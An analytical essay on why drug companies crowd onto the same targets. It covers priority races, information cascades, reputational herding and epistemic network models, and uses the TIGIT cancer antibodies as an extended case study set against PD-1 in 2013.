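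Competing teams still crowd too much, because each compares average returns rather than the marginal returns that matter to the group. The ninth team on A has a 6.4% chance of the prize but raises the chance that anybody succeeds by 1.0 point. The other 5.4 points come out of its rivals' chances. Economists call this business stealing, and it can happen without any team copying another or making a mistake. Stronger evidence can also increase crowding even when the best split stays the same. If A's probability rises to 0.95, the last team leaves B for A, though the best split remains seven and three.

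Science's version of the prize is the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Michael Strevens, another philosopher, defends the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that it is especially good at dividing effort where later successes bring society little extra benefit. As Romero explains the argument, rewarding only the winner draws more scientists to the most promising programmes than rewarding each programme for its expected contribution would. Strevens considers this the better division of effort. His *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the rule can go wrong.

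The drug market rewards latecomers much more than the priority rule does. A patent usually covers a molecule rather than a target, so a company with a different molecule can sell it and take patients from the first drug. This works well when the later drug is better, as tirzepatide was. But a company whose drug is no better can still earn a large income, mostly at its rivals' expense. Lichtenberg and Philipson's estimate of how much patented rivals cost a drug's maker suggests that the amounts are substantial.

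Economic theory doesn't always predict too much duplication. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two companies that can use an established method or try an innovative one, which might not work at all. If the companies are equally good at using the innovative method, their choices produce a breakthrough as fast as possible. Problems arise when one is better at it. With strong patents, the weaker company persists with the innovative method for too long, because its failures discourage the stronger company and so make the weaker one less likely to lose the race.

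Das and Klein also describe earlier models with mixed results. In one, by Dasgupta and Maskin, unusual projects cost more and companies choose projects that are too similar. In another, by Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, equal companies that aren't too averse to risk choose just as society would want. These models show that competition can produce too much convergence even when each company reasons well, though they aren't evidence about particular drug classes.

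### What explorers can't keep

A company that tries something new pays for the attempt, but everyone can learn from the result. Frankel and colleagues tried to measure how much this learning matters in drug development. For each drug candidate, they looked for "successors", later candidates that are chemically similar to it but not to any earlier drug, and added up the successors' revenue. Novel candidates led to more successor revenue than familiar ones, even though fewer novel candidates reached the market. Most successor revenue came from the successors of candidates that had failed.

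They give the example of an HIV vaccine trial that researchers halted in 2013 because the vaccine didn't work. The vaccine used loops of DNA, which often broke down before reaching the cell's nucleus. That problem pointed towards messenger RNA, which doesn't need to reach the nucleus, and towards better protection for the material on its way into the cell. Moderna's and Pfizer-BioNTech's Covid vaccines used both. A company that considers only its own product's sales would count a trial like that as a pure loss.

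Companies seem to require higher expected sales from a novel drug than from a familiar one, whereas they would accept lower expected sales if they fully valued such lessons. They were substantially less likely to take novel candidates into human trials than familiar ones assessed in the same year for the same disease. The novel drugs that won approval earned more than the familiar ones, which suggests that companies had required higher expected sales from them. This extra requirement seems to be larger in disease areas where rivals are more active, as one would expect if companies worry that others will profit from what they learn. Companies that put less weight on future income were also choosier about novel drugs.

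Familiar candidates also have an advantage, because earlier work helps companies reject bad ones before spending much. Frankel and colleagues recognise that other factors could contribute to their findings. For instance, a successor may resemble an earlier candidate without being based on it, and novel drugs may earn more simply because they face fewer close competitors. The study also measures the novelty of a drug's chemistry rather than its target, and a chemically novel molecule can act on a very crowded target, just as a familiar one can act on a new target. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that companies undervalue what others will learn from new chemistry, but only indirect evidence that they neglect new targets.

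### Waiting for someone else to go first

The chance to learn from others can also leave a target with too few teams, because each waits for the others' results. Some waiting is efficient. In the example where A and B serve the same need, suppose the teams could go one at a time and see every earlier result. Up to six teams should try A, each starting only if the earlier ones fail. After six failures, another attempt on A would have a 4.5% chance of success and one on B would have 6%, so the seventh team should try B. Going in sequence avoids many unnecessary trials, but each trial takes years, so patients may wait longer for a treatment.

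A company may also wait for selfish reasons. Suppose that a target has a 50% chance of being valid, a drug against a valid target works 60% of the time, a project costs $100 million and a working drug is worth $400 million to its maker. A company that goes first expects to gain, in millions of dollars,

0.3 × 400 − 100 = 20.

If it lets a rival go first and starts only after the rival succeeds, it expects to gain

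0.3 × (0.6 × 400 − 100) = 42.

Waiting is more profitable if the second drug would be worth more than about $278 million. But the rival can make the same calculation, and if both wait, nobody tests the target. Either company should go ahead if it were sure the other never would, so the likely result is delay rather than permanent neglect.

This is the reverse of Krieger's example, in which a trial by an already committed rival gave a company a reason to start. Here each company hopes that the other will commit. Das and Klein similarly find that when patents are weak, the weaker company gives up the innovative method too early. They also describe a model by Akcigit and Liu that contains both kinds of waste. Companies repeat one another's dead ends, since a company that discovers one may keep quiet while its rival spends money there, and they abandon risky projects too early because they can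 learn from each other.

Strong patents make companies less willing to wait and more willing to duplicate each other's research. In Das and Klein's model, patents of intermediate strength produce the fastest breakthrough. The right strength would be hard to find in practice, partly because it depends on how unequal the companies are, and a single patent law has to cover every disease.

The same industry could therefore have too few companies testing new targets and too many pursuing a target once somebody has good results on it. L.E.K.'s figures, which show few new targets and heavy crowding on familiar ones, are consistent with this but don't prove it, since good new targets may have become harder to find.

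## Herding: how good reasoners can copy one another into error

Competition for a shared prize can put too many companies on one target even when each judges the evidence for itself. Companies can also converge by copying one another, and then they may all choose the wrong target. This can happen even when each company reasons correctly from what it can see and most of them had evidence against that target.

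### What looks like herding

Herding means joining a target because others have, or because joining is safe, and other reasons for joining can look the same from outside.

Companies that pursue the same target may be responding to the same public evidence rather than copying one another. Klinke (2015), in *Enhancing the discovery and development of immunotherapies for cancer*, writes that the high risk of failure in phase 2 "reinforces a herd mentality", and gives the rush into checkpoint drugs as an example. But a company that entered the field because a trial showed that a checkpoint drug prolongs life might well have entered even if no other company had noticed the trial.

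Companies may also be racing, and the Tufts patent and trial dates suggest that many followers were. Unlike herding companies, which find rivals reassuring, racing companies would prefer fewer of them.

Learning from a rival's results isn't herding either, because the results are evidence about the target. The distinction is less clear when a company can see only what its rival decided. In Awaya and Krishna's (2019) model, an established company and a startup race to develop something that may not be feasible, and each can see when the other quits but not what it knows. *Startups and Upstarts*, their paper, mentions a television display technology that Sony publicly abandoned in 2009 and other companies soon abandoned too. Sony's rivals may have drawn a sensible conclusion or copied a mistake, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which.

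### The first four teams

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed how copying other people's decisions can go wrong. In an information cascade, each newcomer rationally copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence, so later choices carry no new information.

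Suppose a disease has two candidate targets, A and B. Exactly one is valid, and at first each is equally likely. Every team runs its own experiment, which points to the valid target 60% of the time. The teams then choose in turn, and each sees the earlier teams' choices but not their results. A team that finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

**Team 1** has only its own result, so it follows it. Say it chooses A. Everyone can now infer that its result favoured A.

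**Team 2** also chooses A if its own result favours A. If its result favours B, the two results cancel out, so the team tosses a coin.

**Team 3** will choose A whatever its own experiment found if it sees that both earlier teams chose A. The probability that both chose A is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48 if A is valid and 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28 if B is valid, so their choices favour A by 12 to 7. A private result for B shifts the odds towards B by a factor of 1.5, which still leaves them at 8 to 7 for A. If one earlier team had chosen A and the other B, their results would have cancelled out, and team 3 would have been in the same position as team 1.

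**Team 4** knows that team 3 would have chosen A in any case, so it learns nothing from team 3's choice. It faces the same odds and also chooses A, as does every team after it.

If q is the accuracy of each result, the first two teams both choose the valid target with probability q(1 + q)/2. They choose different targets with probability q(1 − q), and then the process starts again with the next two. The chance that the crowd settles on the valid target is therefore

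[q(1 + q)/2] / [1 − q(1 − q)] = q(1 + q) / (2(1 − q + q²)).

For q = 0.6, the probability that the crowd settles on the right target is 0.96/1.52, or about 63%, so it settles on the wrong one about 37% of the time. A team working alone would be wrong 40% of the time, so hundreds of teams do hardly better than one. Eleven teams that pooled their results and followed the majority would be wrong only about 25% of the time.

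| Accuracy of each result | One team alone is wrong | The crowd settles on the wrong target | A majority of eleven independent results is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 75% | 25% | 19% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

Banerjee gives a more extreme example, in which 100 people choose between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours the first restaurant. Ninety-nine people have private information that the second is better, but the one person whose information favours the first restaurant chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so she follows general opinion and picks the first restaurant, and everyone else does the same. The second person's choice is reasonable, but it hides her information from the people behind her. Banerjee points out that, before knowing their places in the queue, all 100 people might agree to stop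 the first few from seeing one another's choices.

A slightly better-informed leader can make the whole group less accurate. Suppose team 1's result is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%. Team 2 then copies team 1 even when its own result disagrees, as do all later teams, so the group is right 61% of the time. If team 1's result were right only 59% of the time, team 2 would follow its own, and the group would settle on the valid target about 66% of the time. When a respected company moves first, the others may therefore learn less, even if its judgement is a little better than theirs.

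### A large crowd on little evidence

In the example with 60% accuracy, the cascade rests on an average of 2.6 private results, whether the crowd has ten teams or 200. Later teams add no evidence, so one new public result can end the cascade. Suppose the crowd has chosen A and a public experiment favours B. If such experiments are right more than about 53% of the time, teams whose own results favour B will start acting on them. If they are right more than 72% of the time, the next team will choose B even if its own result favours A.

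Changing the view of a group of teams that had decided independently would take much stronger evidence. If 100 teams each followed their own result and 60 of them chose A, the odds would favour A by more than 3,000 to 1. So a 60–40 majority of independent teams can be far better evidence than a unanimous group in a cascade.

Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this fragility with other causes of conformity, such as punishing people who deviate, which tend to get stronger as more people conform. Copying can also produce a boom followed by a bust. In Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), *Herding through booms and busts*, this happens when a new technology is unproductive but investors' early information about it is too optimistic.

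None of these models shows how common cascades are among drug companies. The drug market also has a safeguard that the example lacks, because a company that joins a crowded target usually has to share the sales. Team 3 preferred A by only 8 to 7, so it would follow its own result and choose B if a drug for A were worth less than seven eighths as much to it as a drug for B. For a team whose result disagrees with the crowd, the odds in favor of the crowd's choice are (1 + q)/(2 − q). More accurate results raise these odds, but never above 2 to 1, so such a team would always leave the crowd if joining it cut the value of its drug by more than half.

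This makes it hard to explain a class with 200 drugs as a pure information cascade, unless companies expect to lose little by entering late. But the people who choose a company's targets may care about more than its expected profit.

### Failing in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers who worry about their reputations may copy others and ignore their own good evidence. Lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), *Reputational Herding*, summarise the mechanism. Able managers each see part of the same truth, so their judgements tend to agree, while less able managers see only unrelated noise. Agreement therefore suggests ability, and managers who fail together can share the blame.

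An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are able. The able ones all see the same evidence about a project, and that evidence is right 80% of the time. Each of the others relies on a separate coin toss. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows who is able. Two managers decide one after the other whether to back the project, and employers later find out whether it was a good one. If employers assume that each decision reflects that manager's own evidence, they will estimate the chance that the second manager is able as follows.

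| Second manager's decision | It proves right | It proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Opposite to the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

Before either decision, the chance that a manager is able is 50%. Failing along with others lowers it only slightly, because even able managers are sometimes misled together. Failing alone lowers it drastically, and being right alone leaves it only slightly higher than being wrong with others.

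Suppose that the first manager backs the project and the second has evidence against it. The evidence is evenly balanced, so both decisions are equally likely to be right. Copying gives the second manager an average rating of 56%, and dissenting gives 33%. Employers who realised that second managers always copy would learn nothing from their agreement and would leave their rating at 50%, which is still higher than the 33% for dissenting.

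Booth made a similar complaint about cautious heads of research in 2012. A manager in this position may join a crowded drug class even if the company's share of the market will be small, because the cost of a poor investment falls mainly on shareholders. The prospect of sharing sales therefore deters such a manager much less than it would deter a company that simply maximised profit.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that reputational herding doesn't usually require able managers to see the same evidence. Suppose that a drug has a 55% chance of working after the two managers' conflicting evidence cancels out. Backing it would make the company $100 million if it works and lose $150 million if it fails, an expected loss of $12.5 million, so the company should decline. But a manager who is judged on predicting correctly would rather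 back it, because it will probably work.

*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which people with strong reputations are less likely to herd, partly because a bad outcome harms them less. If this holds in drug companies, an established research head would be freer to dissent than a new one.

Managers may also prefer to give up when others do. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that managers put off ending failed projects until an industry-wide shock lets them "blend in with the crowd". Similar behavior could help explain why Krieger found that companies end more projects after a close rival fails. Some may already have had bad news about their own projects and used the rival's failure as cover. But the effect was about as large early in phase 2, when few companies would have had such news.

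### Fashion among investors and reviewers

An investor can have good reason to follow other investors without believing they are right. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd on the Street*, compare traders who can hold an asset indefinitely with traders who must sell soon. A long-term trader gains by learning what others don't know, but a short-term trader may gain more by learning what others already know, because the others' trading will affect the price when it is time to sell. Froot and colleagues show that short-term traders may even all study information unrelated to the asset's value.

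Their model concerns financial speculation, but venture investors in drug companies can face a similar problem. If an investor plans to sell before phase 3, the return depends on what the next buyer will pay for a drug against that target. An investor who doubts that the world needs another PD-1 antibody may still fund one if large companies are buying them. Since the investor never had to believe in the target, funding may stop as soon as buyers lose interest, even if the evidence hasn't changed.

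Reviewers can copy one another too. Bikhchandani and colleagues imagine a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper. The referee can't judge the paper perfectly, so the rejection is a reason to think less of it. If the second journal also rejects it, a third referee sees two rejections, although the second may add little evidence to the first. A good paper might become unpublishable this way. Grant applications could have the same problem if reviewers know which other funders rejected them, and a project with one prestigious grant could attract others for equally weak reasons.

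Some scientists may simply prefer to do what their colleagues do. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models researchers who weigh this preference against their beliefs about which option is better. Depending on who is connected to whom, the community may split permanently into groups that act and believe differently. In general, conformity makes an accurate consensus less likely.

### When fast sharing ends exploration

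In a cascade, people go wrong because they can see others' choices but not the evidence behind them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in 2007 and 2010 that a community can settle on the wrong option even when its members share their results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his models and tests how widely the finding holds.

In the 2007 version, doctors choose between an old drug known to work half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. The new drug actually works 50.1% of the time. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and gives a batch of patients whichever drug seems better. The doctors then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and choose again.

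If all the doctors share their results, one unlucky batch can discourage the whole group from using the new drug. Once every doctor has gone back to the old drug, nobody learns anything more about the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. If each doctor hears from only two others, a few may not hear about the bad results and may keep prescribing the new drug long enough to show that it is better. Zollman found that groups with more connections agreed sooner but were less likely to agree on the better drug. He also found that doctors who start with more extreme beliefs can protect the group, because they take longer to change their minds.

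Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with larger differences between the drugs, groups of 4 to 100 doctors, and a wide range of batch sizes. They ran each combination at least 10,000 times. Limited sharing helped noticeably only when there were few doctors, the batches were small, and the drugs were nearly equally effective. In other cases, it slowed learning without making the group more accurate.

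Zollman compared success rates of 50% and 50.1%, a difference that is extremely hard to detect. A trial of the new drug would need nearly a million patients to have a 97.5% chance of showing a success rate above one half. If the drug worked for 60% of patients, fewer than 100 would be enough. Zollman's result is therefore a poor reason to keep the results of a large drug trial secret. It is more relevant to a new field where a few laboratories run small, noisy experiments and might all abandon an idea after the first disappointing result. Even there, a larger experiment may be a better remedy than less communication, because the benefit of limited sharing disappears as experiments get larger.

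### When trial results break a cascade

Information cascades mostly don't apply to drug targets that have reached large trials, because companies can see one another's trial results as well as their choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who also see the evidence behind them. When the evidence is visible, each new result adds to what everyone knows, even if the team that produced it follows the crowd, and enough contrary results will eventually change the crowd's choice.

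Even occasional publication helps considerably. In their example with results that are right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if nobody publishes. This rises to 0.86 if an average of one result per 1,000 people becomes public, and to 0.98 with an average of ten. A successful clinical trial is much stronger evidence than any of these results. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a success multiplied the odds that a target is valid by 20, while a cascade at 60% accuracy rests on odds of only 12 to 7. A failed trial only roughly halved the odds, but that would be enough to bring odds of 12 to 7 below even.

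The size of a company's investment may also reveal how confident it is. If others see only whether it has joined, they can't tell a hesitant company from a confident one. Some economists have therefore argued that herds disappear when investors can invest any amount and others can see how much. Chari and Kehoe reply that herds can still form when investors also choose when to invest.

Public results don't always help, however. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that releasing a weak result before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the first people to choose rely on it and their choices then reveal less about their own evidence. A much-publicised animal study could have this effect on companies deciding whether to pursue a new target. The study could also be wrong, as most of the landmark cancer studies that Amgen tried to repeat may have been. Companies that each rely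 on the same mistaken study can fail together without herding.

Trial results also arrive late. If three companies a year start work on a target and the first results in patients come six years after the first company started, eighteen companies will have joined before anyone knows whether the target works in people. Each can see that others have joined, but much of their laboratory evidence is private. Poor results may end the cascade by deterring newcomers, but most of the companies already working on the target may continue, since few stop soon after a rival fails.

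Some results never become public, because companies often drop projects without announcing it. Others are public but don't help answer the question that matters, as with the LDL reductions from later statins.

Secrecy can also keep companies away from a good target. After Sankyo and Merck both stopped work on statins, a third company might have counted their decisions as two pieces of evidence against the drugs, although both rested largely on the same reports of tumours in dogs. If Sankyo had published the full results, other companies could have judged for themselves whether the tumours mattered at the doses patients would take.

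## Judging a crowd before the outcome is known

Companies can choose a good target by copying one another or a bad one after careful reasoning, so the success of a crowded class doesn't show that they were right to crowd into it. This seriously weakens the argument from statins, GLP-1 agonists and checkpoint inhibitors, because people cite these classes for their success. Someone could argue just as persuasively against crowding by citing the failure of IGF-1R drugs in cancer.

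A fairer sample would include crowded targets whether or not they worked. L.E.K. Consulting's list of 37 targets comes closer, because it includes any target with at least 50 drugs in development. Thirty-one of the 37, or 84%, seem to have had at least one approved drug by the end of 2024. The six without one were tau, a protein that forms tangles in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and five cancer targets: 4-1BB, CD47, B7-H3, GPC3 and TIGIT.

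B7-H3 nearly left that group in 2026. In April, Merck's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan Granted Priority Review in the U.S* (2026) announced that the FDA would review a lung cancer drug that targets B7-H3. But Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew the application in September, after the FDA said the phase 2 data were insufficient, according to the trade site chemXplore's *Daiichi Sankyo and Merck*.

### What the approvals show

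The 84% figure is weaker support for crowds than it seems, because in many cases the approved drug came long before the crowd. L.E.K. counts 68 drugs in development against the opioid receptor that morphine acts on and 65 against the insulin receptor. Doctors were using morphine and insulin long before any of today's companies chose these targets.

Targets that fail also drop off the list. Suppose that four targets become crowded each year before anyone knows whether they work, and only one of them does. If good targets stay crowded for 20 years and bad ones for five, the list would at any time hold 20 good targets and 15 bad ones. More than half of the targets on the list would be good, even though three-quarters of those that became crowded were bad. IGF-1R isn't among the 37 targets on the list, and TIGIT only just is, with exactly 50 drugs.

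An approval also shows only that one drug worked well enough in one disease, not how many teams the target deserved.

One could avoid these problems by listing every target that was crowded but unproven in some past year and following them all. L.E.K.'s six unapproved targets could start such a list for 2024, but six is too few to give a useful success rate. The alternative is to take a single crowd and examine what companies knew when they joined it. TIGIT is a good case because most of the results are in.

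### The case for TIGIT

PD-1 drugs had transformed the treatment of several cancers by the late 2010s, but many patients still didn't respond to them. Companies hoped to help these patients by blocking a second checkpoint at the same time.

TIGIT looked like a natural drug target. Like PD-1, it sits on T cells and restrains them. Tumour cells carry a protein called CD155, which can bind either to TIGIT or to CD226, a receptor that activates the T cell. TIGIT binds CD155 roughly 30 to 100 times more tightly than CD226 does, according to the review *Navigating the gut–metabolite–immune axis*, so CD155 usually binds to TIGIT. An antibody that blocks TIGIT should therefore remove a restraint and leave more CD155 free to bind CD226 and activate the cell.

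The analogy with PD-1 was a good reason to test TIGIT, but it didn't validate the target, because PD-1 drugs would have worked just as well even if TIGIT didn't matter in cancer.

Roche reported the first randomised result in 2020. Its phase 2 trial, CITYSCAPE, gave 135 people with lung cancer the PD-L1 drug atezolizumab plus either Roche's TIGIT antibody tiragolumab or a placebo. Fierce Biotech's *To TIGIT or not to TIGIT?* reports that tumours shrank in 31.3% of patients on tiragolumab and 16.2% of those on placebo. BioWorld quoted an expert who called the results "really huge".

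Those percentages correspond to 21 of 67 patients and 11 of 68, a difference of ten patients. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. Even if the true gap was exactly the one Roche saw, the assumption most favourable to the drug, the result was only about nine times as likely as if tiragolumab did nothing. By Bayes' rule, a company that had thought there was a 10% chance that blocking TIGIT helps to shrink tumours should have raised this to 50% at most. Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate, so this is not the chance that blocking TIGIT helps patients live longer.

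The review gives slightly different figures for the trial, 37% against 21%, and a much larger gap among patients with high PD-L1, 66% against 24%. Roche chose patients with high PD-L1 for SKYSCRAPER-01, its main phase 3 trial. This was sensible, but the subgroup with the best results in a small trial is often the one where chance inflated the results most.

### The rush to join

Other companies moved quickly. Merck had developed its own TIGIT antibody. In 2020 Gilead signed a ten-year partnership with Arcus, a small company that had one. In 2021 Bristol-Myers Squibb paid Agenus $200 million for a TIGIT antibody, GSK paid iTeos $625 million for another, and Novartis paid BeiGene $300 million for an option on a third. These upfront payments came to about $1.1 billion. Fierce Biotech valued the large companies' TIGIT deals at more than $6 billion, but this includes payments due only if the drugs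 did well.

By September 2021, 15 companies were testing TIGIT antibodies in patients, and five of the drugs had reached phase 2 or later, according to *Targeting TIGIT for Immunotherapy of Cancer*. *The Right Key, the Wrong Lock* notes that most of the phase 3 trials began soon after CITYSCAPE, and that companies didn't select patients by any marker other than PD-L1. If TIGIT drugs help only some other recognisable group of patients, nearly all of these trials shared the weakness of not selecting for that group.

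The companies did disagree about one important feature, the antibody's tail. Roche, Merck, GSK and BeiGene used a tail that recruits other immune cells to kill whatever the antibody has bound. Arcus disabled the tail, because TIGIT also sits on the T cells that the drug is supposed to help. In 2021 *Targeting TIGIT for Immunotherapy of Cancer* described an active tail as important to the drugs' effect. So the crowd was testing two ideas about how to block TIGIT, and one might have worked where the other failed.

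### Failures and exits

In the spring of 2022, two of Roche's phase 3 trials, including SKYSCRAPER-01, failed to show that tiragolumab delays the progression of lung cancer. Shares in iTeos and Arcus fell about 27%. Daina Graybosch, an analyst at SVB Securities, told Fierce Biotech she still saw reasons for optimism, because patients on tiragolumab had done somewhat better in SKYSCRAPER-01 and Roche was continuing the trial to measure survival. She also warned that the evidence for TIGIT was best in lung cancer, so if it failed there it might fail everywhere.

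Companies responded very differently, according to *Where next for TIGIT?* in the trade publication OncologyPipeline and *Gilead, Arcus tumble again in TIGIT, triggering 2 trial culls* in BioSpace.

| Company | After the failures of 2022 | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Novartis | Declined its option on BeiGene's drug | Mid-2023 |
| Merck | Began a trial in small-cell lung cancer just as Roche's similar one failed | Late 2024 |
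| BeiGene | Dropped two lung cancer trials but continued a third | 2025 |
| GSK and iTeos | Began their first phase 3 trial in June 2024 | 2025 |
| Roche | Continued trials in several cancers | July 2025 |
| Gilead and Arcus | Gilead invested another $320 million in January 2024 | Stopped their last jointly run phase 3 trial in April 2026 |

Novartis lost its $300 million but avoided paying for the later trials. It could leave more easily than the others because it had bought only an option. GSK waited for its own phase 2 results before starting phase 3 and claimed they had met its criteria, according to OncologyPipeline's *BeiGene bows out of TIGIT*. Gilead could point to Arcus's different antibody. So neither company was simply ignoring Roche's failures, although Clinical Trials Arena called Arcus's own phase 2 results in late 2022 underwhelming. By July 2024 companies had planned 25 late-stage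 trials with 17,938 patients.

That month Roche reported the worst result so far. In SKYSCRAPER-06, patients on tiragolumab, atezolizumab and chemotherapy died sooner than patients on pembrolizumab and chemotherapy. The two groups also received different PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs, so the result doesn't prove that tiragolumab did harm.

The final results of SKYSCRAPER-01 are easier to interpret, since both groups received atezolizumab. *TIGIT in cancer* reports median survival of 23.1 months with tiragolumab and 16.9 without it. The hazard ratio for death was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 1.08, so tiragolumab may have cut the death rate by as much as 29% or raised it by as much as 8%. The result rules out the large benefit that companies had hoped for, but it doesn't show that blocking TIGIT has no effect.

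Roche did have one successful trial, in a type of oesophageal cancer. But the comparison group received only chemotherapy, so atezolizumab could have produced the whole benefit.

The other version of the antibody failed too. Arcus and Gilead stopped a trial in stomach and oesophageal cancer in December 2025 and one in lung cancer in April 2026, both because interim results made success very unlikely. OncologyPipeline's *Another Arcus TIGIT trial flops* describes AstraZeneca as the main company left.

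### What the crowd cost

Zhang and colleagues counted 220 trials of 30 TIGIT drugs, which 21 companies ran between May 2016 and September 2025. The trials involved nearly 49,000 patients and cost an estimated $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion. By November 2025, companies had discontinued eight of the drugs, whose trials accounted for nearly 15,000 of the patients.

These gross totals include everything that companies spent on TIGIT, not just the excess over what an efficient number of teams would have spent. Somebody had to test the target in patients to find out whether it worked, and Roche alone treated about 5,000 people before it gave up. If two programmes of that size were enough, one for each version of the antibody, about 39,000 of the 49,000 patients were excess. If five were needed, because different cancers might respond differently, the excess was about 24,000. The excess would be large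 either way, but the totals can't show which figure is closer.

These patients did not all go without useful treatment, because in many of the trials they received a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug whether or not they also received a TIGIT drug.

Crowding is wasteful when the drugs are likely to fail together, as drugs aimed at the same unproven target often are. Zhang and colleagues argue that crowding multiplies the waste because 95% of cancer drugs fail, but a high failure rate alone doesn't show this. If 30 drugs each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 79%, and making 30 attempts might be an excellent idea.

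### A reasonable bet that lost

Defenders of the TIGIT companies can argue that the companies made a good bet and were unlucky. The biology was plausible, a similar target had already produced some of the best cancer drugs, a randomised trial had given a positive result, and the possible gain was enormous. If a successful class of drugs would have been worth $30 billion, a 12% chance of success would have justified spending $3.6 billion, and in 2021 many well-informed people would have put the chance higher.

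This is a good reason to test TIGIT, and probably to test it with several drugs, though a much weaker one for 21 companies to do so. The 12% calculation compares total cost with total expected benefit, but the first few companies could have provided most of that benefit for a fraction of the money.

It is also hard to say that companies should have waited for better evidence. Roche's first phase 3 results came in 2022, but it didn't have the final survival results of SKYSCRAPER-01 until late 2024. If every company had waited until then and the drug had worked, patients would have got it years later. Merck also had a commercial reason to hurry, since its patent on pembrolizumab expires in 2028. As a compromise, companies could have put most of their effort into lung cancer, where the evidence was best, and expanded into other cancers only if the early results were good.

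*Finding the Right Biomarker Is Key to the TIGIT Puzzle, Experts Say* (Caffrey, 2025) reports that some experts think TIGIT drugs may still work in the right patients, although the industry has judged the target a "bust". Patient selection did matter a great deal for PD-1 drugs in lung cancer. But if these experts are right, that is a further criticism of the crowd, because 220 trials left open the most useful question, which is who benefits.

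### Two separate questions

Arguments about TIGIT often mix up whether there were too many companies with why the companies joined. The answers can combine in four ways.

| | Companies judged the evidence for themselves | Companies copied others or wanted a safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| About the right number of teams | Several companies see a convincing trial, and each has a different way to improve on the first drug | A few companies follow a respected leader to a good target that happens to need a few more teams |
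| Too many teams | Each company correctly expects a profit, but most of it would come from rivals' sales | Companies keep joining because others have, although another team adds almost nothing |

In the earlier examples, teams that copied one another still chose the valid target about 63% of the time. In contrast, nine of the ten prize-seeking teams overcrowded the favourite without copying anyone.

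Zhang and colleagues define herding only by the number of companies, so their definition can't distinguish between the four cases. Their totals make it likely that TIGIT belongs in the bottom row, but don't show which column it belongs in. Most of the companies had read the same encouraging trial. Some may have joined for that reason alone, and others because their rivals had.

Publishing more results would help reduce crowding when companies copy because they can't see one another's evidence. It would do little to deter companies that understand the evidence well and expect to take sales from a rival.

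### Five conditions

An outsider who wants to judge a crowd before the results are in can check five conditions:

1. Someone had validated the target before most teams joined, and the teams relied on that result.
2. The teams had separate evidence, so one misleading result couldn't have fooled them all.
3. The next team would add something that the existing teams wouldn't.
4. Teams leave when the evidence turns against the target.
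5. The next team couldn't do more good elsewhere.

A crowd's efficiency depends only on what the next team would add and whether it could add more elsewhere. Validation of the target, separate evidence and teams' willingness to leave suggest that a crowd is efficient, but each can mislead. Several teams may be justified in testing an unvalidated target if a drug would be extremely valuable, while a fully validated target can still attract far too many teams. Companies can reasonably all rely on the same trial if it is large and well run. A company that continues after a rival fails may still produce a drug for patients if the rival's own mistakes caused the failure.

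These signs are still useful because outsiders can often check them at the time. They can read the trials that companies cite and see who stops after a failure. But anyone judging the crowd can only estimate what another team would add and what it would have done elsewhere.

### TIGIT in 2021 and PD-1 in 2013

PD-1 makes a good comparison because in 2013 it was at a similar stage. The FDA hadn't yet approved a PD-1 drug, and nobody had shown in a randomised trial that one prolonged life.

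| Condition | TIGIT in 2021 | PD-1 in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Weak: one small randomised trial | Fairly strong: lasting responses in several cancers |
| Separate evidence | Little | Yes, from different companies' antibodies |
| Next team adds something | Yes for the first few, doubtful after that | Probably, since there were few teams |
| Exit after bad news | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
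| No better use of the effort | Doubtful for later companies | Probably |

How surprising a result would be if the target were bad matters more than the type of trial that produced it. The PD-1 results available in 2013 came from early trials without a control group, but they showed tumours shrinking in people with advanced melanoma, lung cancer and kidney cancer who were taking no other cancer drug. Such tumours seldom shrink by themselves, so the results would have been very unlikely if PD-1 didn't matter. TIGIT had a positive result from a better type of trial, a randomised one, in 2021. But the case for TIGIT antibodies rested on a ten-patient difference between two groups, and they had rarely shrunk tumours on their own.

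The PD-1 evidence also came from more than one source. Bristol-Myers Squibb and Merck had each seen responses with their own antibody, other companies had seen them with drugs against PD-L1, and ipilimumab had already shown that blocking a different checkpoint could prolong survival. A flaw in one trial or one molecule couldn't have explained all these results. With TIGIT, the other companies had their own laboratory work and small early trials, but Roche had the only persuasive result in patients, and if that result was partly luck, it misled everyone who relied on it.

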